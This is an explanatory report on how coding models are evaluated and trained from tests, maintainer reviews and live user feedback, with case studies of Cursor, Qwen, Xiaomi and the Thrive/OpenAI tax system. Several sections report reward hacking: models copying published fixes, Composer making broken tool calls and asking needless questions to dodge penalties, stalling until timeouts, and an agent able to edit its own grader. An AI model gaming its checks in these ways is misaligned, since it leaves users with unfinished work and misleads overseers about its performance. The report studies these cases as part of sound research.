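Suppose the claims system has an export screen that one manager asked for and then forgot. Its code hasn't changed in three years and has never caused a fault, so it ranks among the best code in the system by survival and fault rate. Survival takes no extra work to record, and the coding-tool company Cursor uses a related measure of whether edits persist. But survival can also mislead because engineers may leave bad code alone for fear of breaking something, and may replace good code because the law has changed.

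Recording how often each part of the system runs helps in interpreting a period without failures. If the merging rule runs 150 times a day, 90 days without a failure means 13,500 successful uses. With 95% confidence, that rules out a failure rate above about 0.02% per use, if the uses are independent. If two people opened the export screen in the same period and it worked both times, the same calculation rules out only failure rates above 78%.

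### Detecting an improvement

Suppose the supplier wants to know whether a new model lowers the share of faulty changes from 6% to 4%. In 400 changes that would be a fall from 24 to 16. But chance alone moves the count between about 15 and 33 in most years, so 16 would prove little. The number of changes needed in each group is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × (0.06 × 0.94 + 0.04 × 0.96) / (0.06 − 0.04)²

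n = 7.85 × 0.0948 / 0.0004 ≈ 1,860

The value 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist to 5%, and 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting one that does. The numbers in the middle measure how much the two counts vary by chance. The two groups need about 3,720 changes in total, more than nine years of maintenance for this insurer. The supplier could reliably detect only a fall to about 2% by comparing one year's 400 changes with another's, so it would have to combine the records of many clients.

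Errors in tracing make the problem worse. Suppose the true rates are 6% and 4%, the supplier uses the original SZZ with the error rates it had on Linux, and the changes it wrongly identifies are spread evenly across both groups. The supplier would then measure rates of about 6.7% and 5.5%, and would need about 6,300 changes in each group to tell them apart. With the 2026 agent's error rates, it would need about 2,800. Better tracing would help such a supplier more than several extra years of records.

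### Passing the tests and being accepted

Researchers can ask maintainers to review code that passes its tests, which can reveal important faults before they cause incidents. For METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed 296 patches by AI agents without being told who had written them. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had accepted, and approved only 68% of these, so their decisions were noisy. After adjusting for that noise, METR found that maintainers would refuse roughly half of the agents' patches that passed the tests. Some of the refused patches had poor style, but others broke other code or didn't solve the problem.

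The agents date from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human contributors, couldn't revise their work after criticism. METR therefore doesn't treat the result as evidence of a basic limit on what models can do.

Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, built a test around the same question. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) had maintainers of 36 projects write down what would make them accept or refuse a patch, a process that took more than 40 hours per task. In one task, the model had to route all warnings through a single new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and sent the remaining lines straight to the error output. The user sees the same text either way, but if somebody later changes where warnings go, only the first line will go to the new place.

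The maintainer foresaw this kind of fault by reading the code, while the insurer would discover it months later. Opus 4.8 led in June with 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. Newer models have since appeared, and Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that Cognition's public leaderboard has moved to version 2.0.

Everyday acceptance decisions are less careful than these. Some reviewers are stricter about code written by AI. In a survey for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), reviewers rated how willing they were to accept changes without an explanation if the changes had passed automated checks. For changes that only reorganise code, 146 reviewers gave a lower rating when an AI had written them, and 21 gave a higher one.

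Other reviewers accept weak work. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 fixes that coding agents wrote to make software faster and that maintainers accepted. Nine gave no significant speedup or made the software slower. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with the fix also passed on the old, slow code, so they could not show that the fix had helped. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) found that developers accepted 73.5% of AI changes that reorganised code, many of which triggered new warnings from automatic code checkers.

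### Models that build on earlier code

A more direct way to measure maintainability is to have someone change the code again. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) has a model write a small program and then update it to meet a series of new requirements. The benchmark contains 36 problems with a total of 196 stages. In one problem, the program initially searches Python files but must later handle other languages, so a model that has written Python-specific rules throughout has to rewrite much of its work.

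None of the 15 models finished a whole problem. The best, GPT 5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of the stages. That score is low partly because an early mistake counts again at every later stage, and it rises to 28.1% when tests from earlier stages are excluded. In 77% of the runs, the program's complexity became more concentrated in functions that were already complicated. Models told to write clean code started with better code, but it deteriorated just as fast. The newest models tested were GPT 5.5 and Opus 4.7, so current ones may do better.

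SlopCodeBench compares the models' programs with unrelated human projects, which makes it hard to separate the effects of bad code from those of hard tasks. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, avoided this problem by giving an agent the same task twice, once on human code and once on code that an agent had rewritten to pass the same tests. Agents mostly did worse on the agent's code, by up to 13.1 percentage points. When only one of the two attempts succeeded, it was the one on human code 64.3% of the time.

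The usual measures of code quality, such as how many branches a function has, mostly didn't explain the gap. Small differences in how the code checked inputs and handled errors explained more of it. So a lab that rewarded simple-looking code might get simpler code that is no easier to maintain.

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, reached a more reassuring conclusion. They took 100 sequences of three real changes from 50 Python projects and had agents attempt each later change twice, once starting from the developers' code and once from the agent's own. Agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer tasks when they started from their own code, but two thirds of those starting points already failed tests from earlier changes. The disadvantage disappeared when the agent's code passed all the earlier tests and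 the next task still needed doing.

The two studies don't fully agree, because Patel and colleagues also required the agent's code to pass the original tests and still found a gap. Task size may explain the disagreement. A typical change in Pan and colleagues' set alters 17 lines in one file, while Patel and colleagues found larger gaps for new features and reorganised code than for bug fixes. The studies also used different models.

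If Pan and colleagues are right about ordinary maintenance, a supplier can avoid most of the damage by rerunning every old test before it accepts a change, which doesn't require years of service records. The records would then be most useful for large changes and for faults that no test covers. Neither study measured human hours, though, because an AI agent did the later work in both.

A lab can also run the same task from two starting points to get a substitute for H in the reward. The insurer can't know how long the 45-day change would have taken with better code, but a lab can have an agent make that change to both versions and compare the effort. SWE-CI already scores agents on whether later changes to their code work, and *SWE-Milestone* (2026) replays the histories of open-source projects as chains of dependent tasks. A lab could use such a score as a reward within hours, without waiting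 for a real client to need the next change.

### Training on more than tests

Labs have begun to train on judgements of quality as well as on tests. Dong, Zhao and colleagues at Xiaomi developed Gagar, a method for ranking solutions that all pass (*Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL*, 2026). An AI grader examines every attempt at a task side by side. It scores the passing attempts on how precise the code is, how little it changes, whether the approach suits the problem, whether the code has side effects, and whether it fits the existing code. Each passing attempt then gets a factor between 0 and 1.

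Suppose a model makes four attempts at the grace-period repair and three pass. Ordinary training subtracts the average reward of 0.75 from each attempt's reward, so each pass gets +0.25 and the failure gets −0.75. Gagar multiplies each +0.25 by the attempt's factor and divides by the average factor, which is 0.683 in this example.

| Attempt | Factor | Ordinary adjustment | Gagar |
|---|---|---|---|
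| Stores the figure once | 1.00 | +0.25 | +0.37 |
| Stores it once, with an unneeded extra function | 0.85 | +0.25 | +0.31 |
| Copies it into eleven places | 0.20 | +0.25 | +0.07 |
| Fails the tests | none | −0.75 | −0.75 |

The division keeps the total for the passing attempts at 0.75, which balances the failure. When Dong and colleagues left out the division, penalties outweighed encouragement, the model's attempts kept getting longer, and its results became unstable.

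After 28 steps of training with Gagar, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Flash solved 62.2% of DeepSWE, a set of long programming tasks, compared with 50.2% for the same model trained on tests alone. That gap overstates Gagar's benefit, because the tests-only run had fallen from 58.5% eight steps earlier. Comparing that earlier score with Gagar's best result, 63.4%, gives a fairer estimate of about five points.

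The evidence that the code itself improved is weaker. Claude Opus 5 reviewed solutions to 30 tasks, and Gagar's passing solutions had an average win rate of 69.8%. But Opus 5 applied the same five criteria that the training had rewarded, and nobody maintained the code afterward.

The Qwen team at Alibaba argues in *The Verification Horizon* (2026) that checking code has become harder than producing it. A good check should be easy to run at scale, close to what the user wants, and hard to cheat, and the team thinks most existing checks meet only two of these criteria. Tests, for example, are easy to run at scale and fairly hard to cheat but cover little of what the user wants. By the same criteria, incidents in live software are close to what the client cares about and hard to fake, but they occur far too slowly and rarely to grade millions of attempts.

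Models can cheat even when they are graded by tests. Qwen's models sometimes engaged in reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the reward instead of doing the task. Some looked up the published fix online. Across three benchmarks, a model trained on tests alone passed 28.57% of its attempts using such shortcuts. When the team monitored each attempt and penalised shortcuts during training, this fell to 0.56%, and the share of attempts solved without shortcuts rose from 40.22% to 60.53%.

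The team also trained on real users' reactions. It collected 125,528 sessions in which the company's senior engineers worked with a coding assistant, and used a model to classify whether each of the engineers' replies approved or rejected the assistant's last piece of work. About 20% of the replies were negative and 3.5% were positive, because satisfied engineers usually moved on to the next request. A model trained towards the approved work and away from the rejected work scored 28.1% on an internal benchmark, compared with 14.8% for a model trained to imitate all of it.

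Leaving out the rejected work altogether lowered the average score on three public benchmarks from 41.8% to 37.2%, while giving that work slightly less weight raised it to 44.4%. The insurer's supplier should therefore be wary of deleting the 24 changes that it linked to faults. Most of the code in them is probably sound, and SZZ may have misidentified half of them.

Neither the Qwen team nor Xiaomi trained on real incidents. Qwen's training signal ends with the conversation, so it misses any fault an engineer discovers days after approving a patch. Defect predictors learn from real faults, but they only estimate which changes are risky. It is uncertain whether anyone has published an experiment that trains a code-writing model on incidents in live software.

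## Turning client feedback into a better system or a better model

Incidents in live software happen too rarely and unfold too slowly to train a model on, but people correct software's mistakes every day, and several companies now use those corrections. Suppose the model in the insurer's claims system reads handwritten forms and often enters the date a customer reported a loss as the date the loss happened. The clerks correct this mistake 300 times in a month. The supplier could respond in four ways.

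The AI company could change the harness, for example by adding an instruction that explains the two dates and a check that flags claims where they are the same. It could use the corrected forms to tune a copy of the model for this insurer alone, or add them to the training data of the general model that every customer uses. Or its engineers could tell its researchers that the model confuses dates on handwritten forms, and the researchers could make thousands of new forms to train it on.

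| What changes | Who gains | What the lab's trainers need from the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| The insurer's harness | The insurer, and later clients if the code is reusable | Nothing |
| A copy of the model | The insurer | The corrected forms, for this copy only |
| The general model, trained on client records | Every customer | The corrected forms |
| The general model, trained on new data | Every customer | A description of the weakness |

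Of the four methods, only changing the harness leaves the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, unchanged. Companies use words such as "learning" and "self-improving" for all four, so readers can't tell from these words alone which method a company means.

### The tax system built by Thrive Holdings and OpenAI

*Building self-improving tax agents with Codex* (Srinivasan, Shamdasani and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of feedback improving a client's system. Engineers from Thrive Holdings and OpenAI spent six months building Tax AI for Crete, a network of more than 30 accounting firms. An accountant uploads a client's documents, and Tax AI drafts the tax return for the accountant to review. Data entry alone can take eight hours for a moderately or highly complex return.

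A landlord reporting rental income, for example, may send handwritten notes, emails and spreadsheets. Tax AI sorts the documents, extracts each figure with a citation to its source, and enters it in the right field of the accountants' tax software. The accountant corrects the draft return and files it. The system keeps the value Tax AI proposed, the accountant's change, and the value in the filed return.

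A difference between the draft and the filed return isn't always a mistake by Tax AI, as these invented examples show.

| Field | Tax AI's draft | Filed return | Reason for the difference | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days rented at a fair price | Blank | 365 | Tax AI missed the number in the landlord's notes | Group it with similar misses |
| Depreciation | Blank | $3,636 | The tax software carried it over from last year | Ignore it |
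| Repairs | $1,400 | $900 | The accountant treated $500 as an improvement to the house | Ask the product team |

In the early weeks, engineers had to ask the accountants which kind of difference they were looking at. The team then built a process that handles most of the sorting and much of the repair:

1. The system compares each field of the draft with the filed return and notes whether the difference seems to need action.
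2. It groups similar differences, such as repeated failures to fill in the number of rental days.
3. After a review, a repeated failure becomes an evaluation set, made up of source documents and the values that Tax AI should have extracted from them.
4. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, receives the evaluation set and a copy of the product's code. It can also read, but not alter, the original documents and the record of what Tax AI did with them. It looks for the cause, which might be a field that the product doesn't support or a figure that ended up in the wrong place.
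5. Codex changes the code, reruns the evaluation set and a wider set of older tests, and proposes the change. An engineer decides whether to release it.

Codex may also conclude that the grader wrongly counts an accountant's legitimate preference as an error. It can then edit the grader, which is in the same copy of the code as the product. Sometimes this is the right fix, but it also lets an agent raise its score by making the test easier. The engineer's review is the main protection against this, and it would be stronger if changes to a grader always came as a separate proposal.

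Tax AI is "self-improving" in the sense that a coding agent, Codex, repairs the code that chooses documents, extracts figures and fills in fields. Engineers remain responsible for the design and the releases. This process doesn't change any model's weights, and Srinivasan and colleagues describe no training. OpenAI researchers took part in the project, so they saw where the model failed, but OpenAI hasn't announced any training that came from it.

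Tax AI processed 7,000 returns in its first season. It saved accountants about a third of their preparation time and raised throughput by about 50%. These are probably the same gain, because someone who needs two thirds of the time for each return can prepare 1.5 times as many. One senior accountant's preparation time fell from 180 hours to 15, a 92% drop that must be far from typical.

The reported rise from 25% to 86% within six weeks refers to the share of returns in which Tax AI filled in at least 75% of the fields correctly. A return with 200 fields can meet that threshold and still leave the accountant 50 to fix. A threshold can also exaggerate gains in accuracy. If every return went from 74% to 76% of fields correct, the share above the threshold would jump from zero to 100%. Srinivasan and colleagues add that the shares of returns with 90% and 100% of fields correct grew even faster,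 and that drafts reach "up to 97% accuracy", which is a best case, not an average.

Tax AI probably did improve, since its scores rose even as it moved from simple wage and income forms to partnerships and rental property. But there was no comparison group, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from Codex's repairs rather than from the engineers, accountants learning to use the tool, or any change of model during the season.

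Repairs also took more human work than "self-improving" suggests. The system needed about six weeks and substantial engineering oversight to extract rental income values with 90% precision and recall. The parts built for rental income then made it easier to add business income and itemised deductions. Thrive Holdings and OpenAI are now using the same design for bookkeeping, audit and IT support.

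### Tuning a model for one client

A similar process could probably correct most of the insurer's confused dates within weeks. It would help less if the model couldn't read the handwriting, because better instructions don't give a model an ability it lacks, though tuning might.

In Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, who leads research on Cursor's coding model Composer 2, compares a model to a storage drive with limited space. Cassano argues that a model with only one job can use all of its space for that job, and can therefore be smaller and cheaper. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) supports this. Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, an open model that scored 36.0% on Cursor's own test, CursorBench. After further training on code and reinforcement learning in simulated Cursor sessions, the model scored 61.3%, close to GPT-5.4 (63.9%)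 and above Opus 4.6 (58.2%), at a much lower cost than either. Composer 2 had an advantage because Cursor wrote the test and trained the model in the harness used for testing, but a client that tunes a model for its own system wants that advantage.

Microsoft's Dragon Copilot helps doctors write clinical notes. Microsoft reports that a team tuned its model on a repository of clinical data and kept refining it with customer feedback. It says the latest versions outperform the underlying general models by about 50%, but doesn't define the measure. The team also tests each new general model and switches when the gain is large enough. To stay ahead of general models, an insurer would also have to pay for tuning repeatedly. If it tuned a model in January, a new general model might read the forms better by June.

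Training usually needs a simulated workplace, and building a convincing copy of a claims office is expensive. Raymond Feng's talk to AI engineers, *Learning on the job* (2026), describes a way to avoid this. The client runs its own harness as usual, and the training company records only what the harness sends to the model and what the model answers, so the model practises in the system where it will work. But the common training method compares several attempts at the same task, and a live conversation allows only one because nobody can restart it. If a customer replies angrily to a question about the date of a loss, the record can't show how the customer would have reacted to a different question.

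Even a complete record may be unsuitable for reinforcement learning. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Train What You Deploy*, point out that a harness often rewrites a conversation before passing it to the model. Models process text in fragments called tokens, and software that reconstructs a prompt from a log may also divide the text differently. Training would then connect an answer to an input the model never received. A harness also makes its own requests, such as to summarise a long conversation, and a simple log mixes these with the model's decisions about the task.

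Li and colleagues therefore have the training system generate and record every answer while the agent works. Their small models solved 37 and 44 of 100 test tasks, each three more than models trained with a standard formula. The experiment compares formulas, not ways of keeping logs, and a difference of three tasks could easily be chance. Their technical argument still matters for a services business, because it means that a lab that wants to use client work for reinforcement learning has to set up the recording before the work begins. Old project archives can still supply evaluation sets, which need only a task and a way to check the result.

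### Cursor Tab

Cursor has published more than any other company about training a model on live users' responses. It began with Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit and lets the programmer accept it with one key. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) describes how Cursor used programmers' responses to these suggestions to train Tab.

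They wanted Tab to show a suggestion only if the programmer had at least a 25% chance of accepting it. In a simplified version of their reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is:

0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

The average reward is positive only when p is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance of being accepted has an average reward of 0.15, so the model should show it. One with a 10% chance has an average reward of −0.15, so the model should not show it. The real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on whether it leads to further suggestions elsewhere in the code. GitHub Copilot had earlier used a separate small model to hide low-scoring suggestions, whereas Cursor changed the model that writes them.

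The calculation behind each update assumes that users were responding to the current version of the model. Cursor therefore had to release every new version to users before it could compute the next update, which took 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes for the same amount of typing, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), so the benefit was fewer interruptions rather than more useful code. For example, programmers who had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions would now accept about 30 of 79 and reject 49 instead of 70.

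### A new version of Composer every five hours

Composer is a full coding agent and does longer jobs than Tab. Cursor trains it mostly in simulation, but Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, argue that simulating the computer is much easier than simulating the person who directs the work. In March 2026 they described a way to train on real users instead:

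1. Cursor gives users the current version and collects billions of tokens from their sessions.
2. It turns the users' responses into rewards. Part of the reward depends on the edits that Composer makes, but Cursor hasn't published the formula.
3. It calculates how to adjust all of the model's weights and makes the adjustment.
4. It runs the new version on its evaluation sets, including CursorBench, to check that nothing has become significantly worse.
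5. If the results are good, it releases the new version and starts again.

One cycle takes about five hours, so the data comes from a version close to the current model, as with Tab. Jackson and colleagues warn that training on sessions from older versions would make it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it still helps.

The regression tests also come from ordinary work. CursorBench consists of tasks from the coding sessions of Cursor's own engineers. The median task requires changes to 181 lines, compared with 7 to 10 in two well-known public tests, but the typical request is less than a third as long as in those tests. In one task, an engineer complains that a program reports failure after three attempts even though the second and third succeeded. The logs contain unrelated warnings, and the cause is a fault in the tool that converts the source code into its final form. An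 insurer's supplier could make a similar test from the 400 changes it makes each year.

Live training has drawbacks, which is why Cursor still does most of its training in simulation. In simulation, a model can attempt one task 16 or 128 times, and comparing the attempts shows how good each one was. Suppose a model usually succeeds at an easy request 95% of the time and at a hard one 10% of the time. If a success scores 1 and the trainer subtracts the success rate for that request, a success earns 1 − 0.95 = 0.05 on the easy request and 1 − 0.10 = 0.90 on the hard one, so training concentrates on the unusual success. With a live user, the model gets only one attempt at each request. If the trainer can only subtract an overall average of, say, 0.60, both successes earn 0.40, and the trainer needs far more data to find out what the model did well.

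Cassano adds that live training leaves expensive processors idle while Cursor waits for responses. Bad experiments also reach paying customers. The model has to be good before live training starts, because people who dislike it stop using it and give no feedback. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks AI, which supplied computing systems for Composer's training, called the live stage "the cherry on top".

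### Reading the A/B results

Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which gives different versions to different groups of users. With the improved version, edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and latency, the time users wait, fell by 10.3%.

These are small gains in quality and a larger one in speed. If the percentages are relative, a complaint rate of 10% of sessions, for example, would fall to about 9.7%. Jackson and colleagues don't report the starting rates, the number of users, the margins of error or how long an edit had to stay in the code to count. A company of Cursor's size can measure differences of 2–3% reliably, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but outsiders can't check this.

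The test also doesn't show why the numbers changed. Users who wait less may complain less even if the code is no better. Edits can also persist more often because the model has stopped attempting difficult ones. Suppose a model makes 80 safe edits, of which 90% persist, and 20 risky ones, of which half persist, so that 82% persist overall. If the model then skips half of the risky edits, 77 of 90 persist, or about 86%. The measure has improved by more than 4%, although the model edits no better than before. Cursor found that training had at one point pushed Composer toward skipping risky edits.

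The test also does not measure whether the code was correct, secure or easy to maintain. Composer's users usually respond within an hour, long before most incidents or maintenance costs appear.

### Broken tool calls and needless questions

Jackson and colleagues describe two cases of reward hacking by Composer. Both exploited the way Cursor handled attempts that produced no edit to grade.

To read a file or run a command, Composer has to send a request in the right format, known as a tool call. Cursor at first discarded any training example with an invalid call, and as a result Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks where it would probably fail. Training made its other failed attempts at these tasks less likely but never penalised the discarded ones, so broken calls became relatively more likely. Cursor fixed this by keeping such attempts in the data and treating them as bad examples.

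Feng describes almost the same fault in a different training run. The simulated computers had a time limit, and the trainers discarded attempts that exceeded it. On hard problems, a model could make many slow tool calls in quick succession until time ran out, and its failure would disappear from the data. Discarding attempts is reasonable when the model can't cause the failure, as in SWE-Master, but dangerous when it can.

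Composer's other hack, which was harder to recognise, was to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of the reward came from the model's edits, so an edit that the user disliked could earn a penalty, while a question could not. Suppose an edit earns 1 if the user keeps it and −1 if the user removes it. With a chance p of being kept, editing earns 2p − 1 on average and asking earns 0. Asking earns more whenever p is below 50%, even if the request was clear. Jackson and colleagues write that without a fix, the rate of editing would have fallen steeply.

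They noticed the change through monitoring and altered the reward, which stabilised the rate, but they haven't published the new reward. One possible fix is a small penalty, like the one in HiL-Bench, for questions that the user didn't need to answer. With a penalty of 0.4, editing would be the better choice whenever p was above 30%. If the penalty were too high, the agent would instead guess what the insurer means by "block duplicates" and never ask the clerk.

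Tab's reward also gives zero for doing nothing, which works as intended because a programmer who sees no suggestion keeps typing. But when a programmer asks Composer to fix something, a needless question wastes their time, and Composer's original reward didn't account for that.

Training can encourage behaviour that nobody meant to reward. In another of Feng's examples, network problems made about 10% of tool calls fail, and a failed call could ruin the whole attempt. At that rate, an attempt with five calls avoids any failure 59% of the time (0.9⁵), and one with 20 calls does so 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). Training therefore favoured short attempts, and the model's responses became shorter and shorter, although length wasn't part of the reward.

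### Shortcuts that live users notice and miss

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes cheating more likely, because the model can exploit every step between the user's screen and the training data. They argue that it also makes cheating harder to get away with, because real users object when their work isn't done, whereas a model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score.

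Live work prevents models from taking the common shortcut of finding an existing solution, because a programmer's new problem doesn't have one yet. A practice task usually has a known answer, and a capable model may find it. Robinson (2026), in *Recursive Model Improvement*, a talk about Cursor's methods, reports that agents searched a repository's history for the finished solution and looked online for copies of public tests. Cursor now removes the history during such tests and limits which websites the agent can reach. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a model that used a leftover file from a code-checking tool to work out what a deleted function had looked like.

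But live users can only penalise problems they notice. A clerk at the insurer would soon complain about an agent that kept asking questions, but wouldn't notice that a patch stores the 30-day grace period in eleven places or hides an error message without fixing the error. Another problem with Tab's reward, according to an anonymous commenter on Hacker News, is that people sometimes accept a flawed suggestion because accepting it is less work than editing it. Training on acceptance would then favour code that is almost right. Users who give up also send no follow-up message, so some dissatisfaction is never recorded.

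Cursor's cases only partly support its argument. Its staff caught the needless questions by tracking how often Composer edited code, and they don't mention complaints from users. Live training therefore seems to need both users who care about the result and engineers who track behaviour that the reward leaves out, such as the share of invalid tool calls. Data on incidents and maintenance hours would fill some of the remaining gaps, but it arrives too slowly for a five-hour cycle.

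When a lab finds a model using a shortcut, it can either penalise the model or repair the check that allowed the shortcut. Cursor repaired the check in the case of its broken tool calls. *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (2026) compares the two approaches over 20 training runs with a small model. Penalties from a monitor that judged the model's output either encouraged misleading explanations or punished valid solutions. Repairing the faulty checks during training avoided both problems and preserved the model's coding ability. The experiment covered only short Python editing tasks.

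Penalties worked better for the Qwen team, whose monitor looked at the actions the model took as it worked. Actions may be harder to disguise than an explanation. The team had also repaired the environment first. After the repair, according to *The Verification Horizon*, attempts that searched the repository's history or tampered with tests succeeded less often than average, so there was less to gain from cheating.

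### General models trained on user data

Composer specializes in coding, but all of Cursor's customers share it, so one company's corrections can improve the tool for its competitors. Cursor's data has since been used to train a broader model, Grok 4.5. According to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, Cursor and SpaceXAI trained the model jointly for work in software, finance, law and other fields. The training data included trillions of tokens from Cursor that record how developers work and interact with agents. Cursor (2026) announced in August that SpaceX had completed its purchase of the company.

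This is the clearest public example of a company using records of customers' work to train a general model. Nobody has published a comparison with the same model trained without the records, so it's unclear how much they helped. Grok 4.5's score on CursorBench can't show this either, because CursorBench draws on Cursor's own code, and an earlier copy of that code had accidentally entered the training data. Cursor disclosed the mistake and removed the code for later models. A supplier that trains on client records could make the same mistake if it also uses some of those records to test the model. Permission is another difficulty, and The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* shows that even the company holding the data may be unsure where it has gone.

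Published accounts of later models put more weight on other kinds of data. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) describes data generated by models, worked examples rewritten by Grok 4.5, and reinforcement learning on practice tasks. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* describes a larger base model and a longer run of reinforcement learning on problems that take many hours. Grok 4.7 scored 46.3% on CursorBench 4.0, up from 40.4% for Grok 4.6. Neither account mentions rewards from live users. Cursor may still use them, but no newer A/B results for live training seem to be public.

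Long tasks make live rewards harder to use. Jackson and colleagues expect that agents will soon return to the user only every few hours, so users will respond less often, although each response will be about a finished piece of work.

For Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, Cursor used written hints to show the model which step of a long session had gone wrong. Suppose the model gives a 30% probability to calling a tool that doesn't exist (the percentages here are invented). When Cursor inserts a reminder of the available tools at that point, the probability falls to 2%. Cursor then trains the model, at that step only, to move towards the lower probability without the reminder.

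A client's comment could in principle serve as such a hint. The comment "The date at the top is when we received the form" explains the insurer's problem far better than a rejected claim does. However, Cursor wrote its own hints. Feng considers learning from customers' written feedback an unsolved problem, with results so far limited to narrow behaviours.

### Asking researchers for new examples

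A services business has too little feedback to copy Cursor's five-hour cycle. If a lab maintained systems for 200 clients like the insurer, it would make 80,000 changes a year, or about 46 every five hours. Each change might come with much better information than a keystroke in an editor, but 46 of them can't replace billions of tokens. Researchers can still use them to learn what kind of training data is missing.

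OpenAI works this way on the project in Japan that Colin Jarvis described to Ojstersek. Moving just one of the client's old systems to newer technology can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. An engineer might spend one day learning from the payments team what a successful move requires, and the next turning the answers into tests. When the engineers asked the researchers for more COBOL-to-Java examples, the engineers named the type of task the model made mistakes on rather than just forwarding the client's problem. Jarvis said the aim is to improve the model for every customer.

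Jarvis didn't specify the mistakes, but a plausible example shows why such a request can be enough. When a COBOL program stores an amount in a field with two decimal places, it normally cuts off any further digits unless the programmer has asked for rounding. Interest of 1.5% on $333.00 is $4.995, which COBOL would store as $4.99. A Java translation that rounds would produce $5.00, and that one-cent difference matters when a bank has millions of accounts.

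Researchers can write thousands of small COBOL programs with calculations like this one, have the model translate them, and run both versions on the same inputs. The reward is 1 if the outputs match and 0 if they don't. The researchers don't need the client's code for any of this. The engineers can then run the improved model on the client's own tests, which is a fair check because the model never trained on them. Ojstersek's account documents the request but doesn't include the result of such a check.

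Cursor uses feedback in a similar way alongside its live training. Robinson explains that users rate answers and leave comments, which Cursor sorts into types of weakness. Its staff then build evaluation sets and harder practice tasks for those weaknesses. One set tests whether a model can use the logs, chat messages and documents from a real incident to reach the same diagnosis as the engineers. This is still difficult for many models. To produce many practice tasks, Cursor has an agent remove a feature from a working program but keep the feature's tests. The model being trained then has to rebuild the feature. Composer 2.5 trained on 25 times as many artificial tasks as Composer 2.

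GitHub Copilot offers some evidence that a coding tool can improve without training on its customers' private work. Microsoft trained a newer version of Copilot's code-completion model on more than 400,000 samples from public repositories, then used reinforcement learning on artificial data. Users then kept over 30% more of the suggested code. Microsoft changed the editor's interface at the same time, so the increase can't be attributed to the model alone.

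New data works best for weaknesses that researchers can describe and reproduce. It suits the confused dates on the insurer's forms, because a researcher can print two dates on a form and know which one is correct. The shared code for storm claims is harder to reproduce, because nobody outside the insurer would think of inventing it. A lab could still create tasks in which a simulated clerk knows an unwritten rule, as HiL-Bench does, and train the model to ask about it. That training would better prepare the model to discover the storm rule, but an engineer or an agent would still have to learn the rule from the insurer's clerks.

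## Comparing service records with other sources of training data

A lab that wants its models to cope with unwritten rules, such as the insurer's code for storm claims, can find examples without building claims systems. It can buy practice tasks or the archives of closed companies, or pay experts to write down what they know. It can also generate projects automatically, or use the records of its own engineers and products. Running a services business for its data makes sense only if clients' projects contain something these sources lack, or if the records cost less.

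### Buying practice tasks

Barber and Denain, writing for Epoch AI in early 2026, gathered answers from 18 people at labs and at companies that sell training environments. Several put the price of a single task at $200 to $2,000. A very complex software task can cost $20,000, but this is rare.

An environment that many tasks share costs more. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) puts the price of a website copy at about $20,000 and reports that OpenAI has bought hundreds of them to train ChatGPT Agent, which operates websites for its users. Three hundred would cost about $6m, and OpenAI can reuse them for later models. A faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack costs closer to $300,000, according to one of Barber and Denain's interviewees.

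The quality of the tasks that labs buy varies widely. A lab researcher told Barber and Denain that many sellers produce buggy copies of websites that are useless for training. A bad task also wastes the computing a lab spends on it, which Mechanize estimates at about $2,400 per task. With that included, paying $2,000 for a task instead of $200 raises the total cost by only 69%, from $2,600 to $4,400, so a lab can afford to pay more for realistic tasks.

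Estimates of total spending on environments differ widely. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1bn on them in the following year. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* estimates that Anthropic was spending tens of millions of dollars a year, under contracts signed in 2025 that were growing rapidly. Both could be right, because Anthropic may not have spent the amount it discussed, and Wing VC counted only sellers of coding and computer-use environments.

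A lab's rivals can often buy the same tasks, and exclusive rights to them cost four to five times as much. Forbes reported that the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500m a year with American data firms, though that figure covers far more than environments, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*. Records from a lab's own client projects wouldn't be on sale to anyone else.

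### Buying the archives of closed companies

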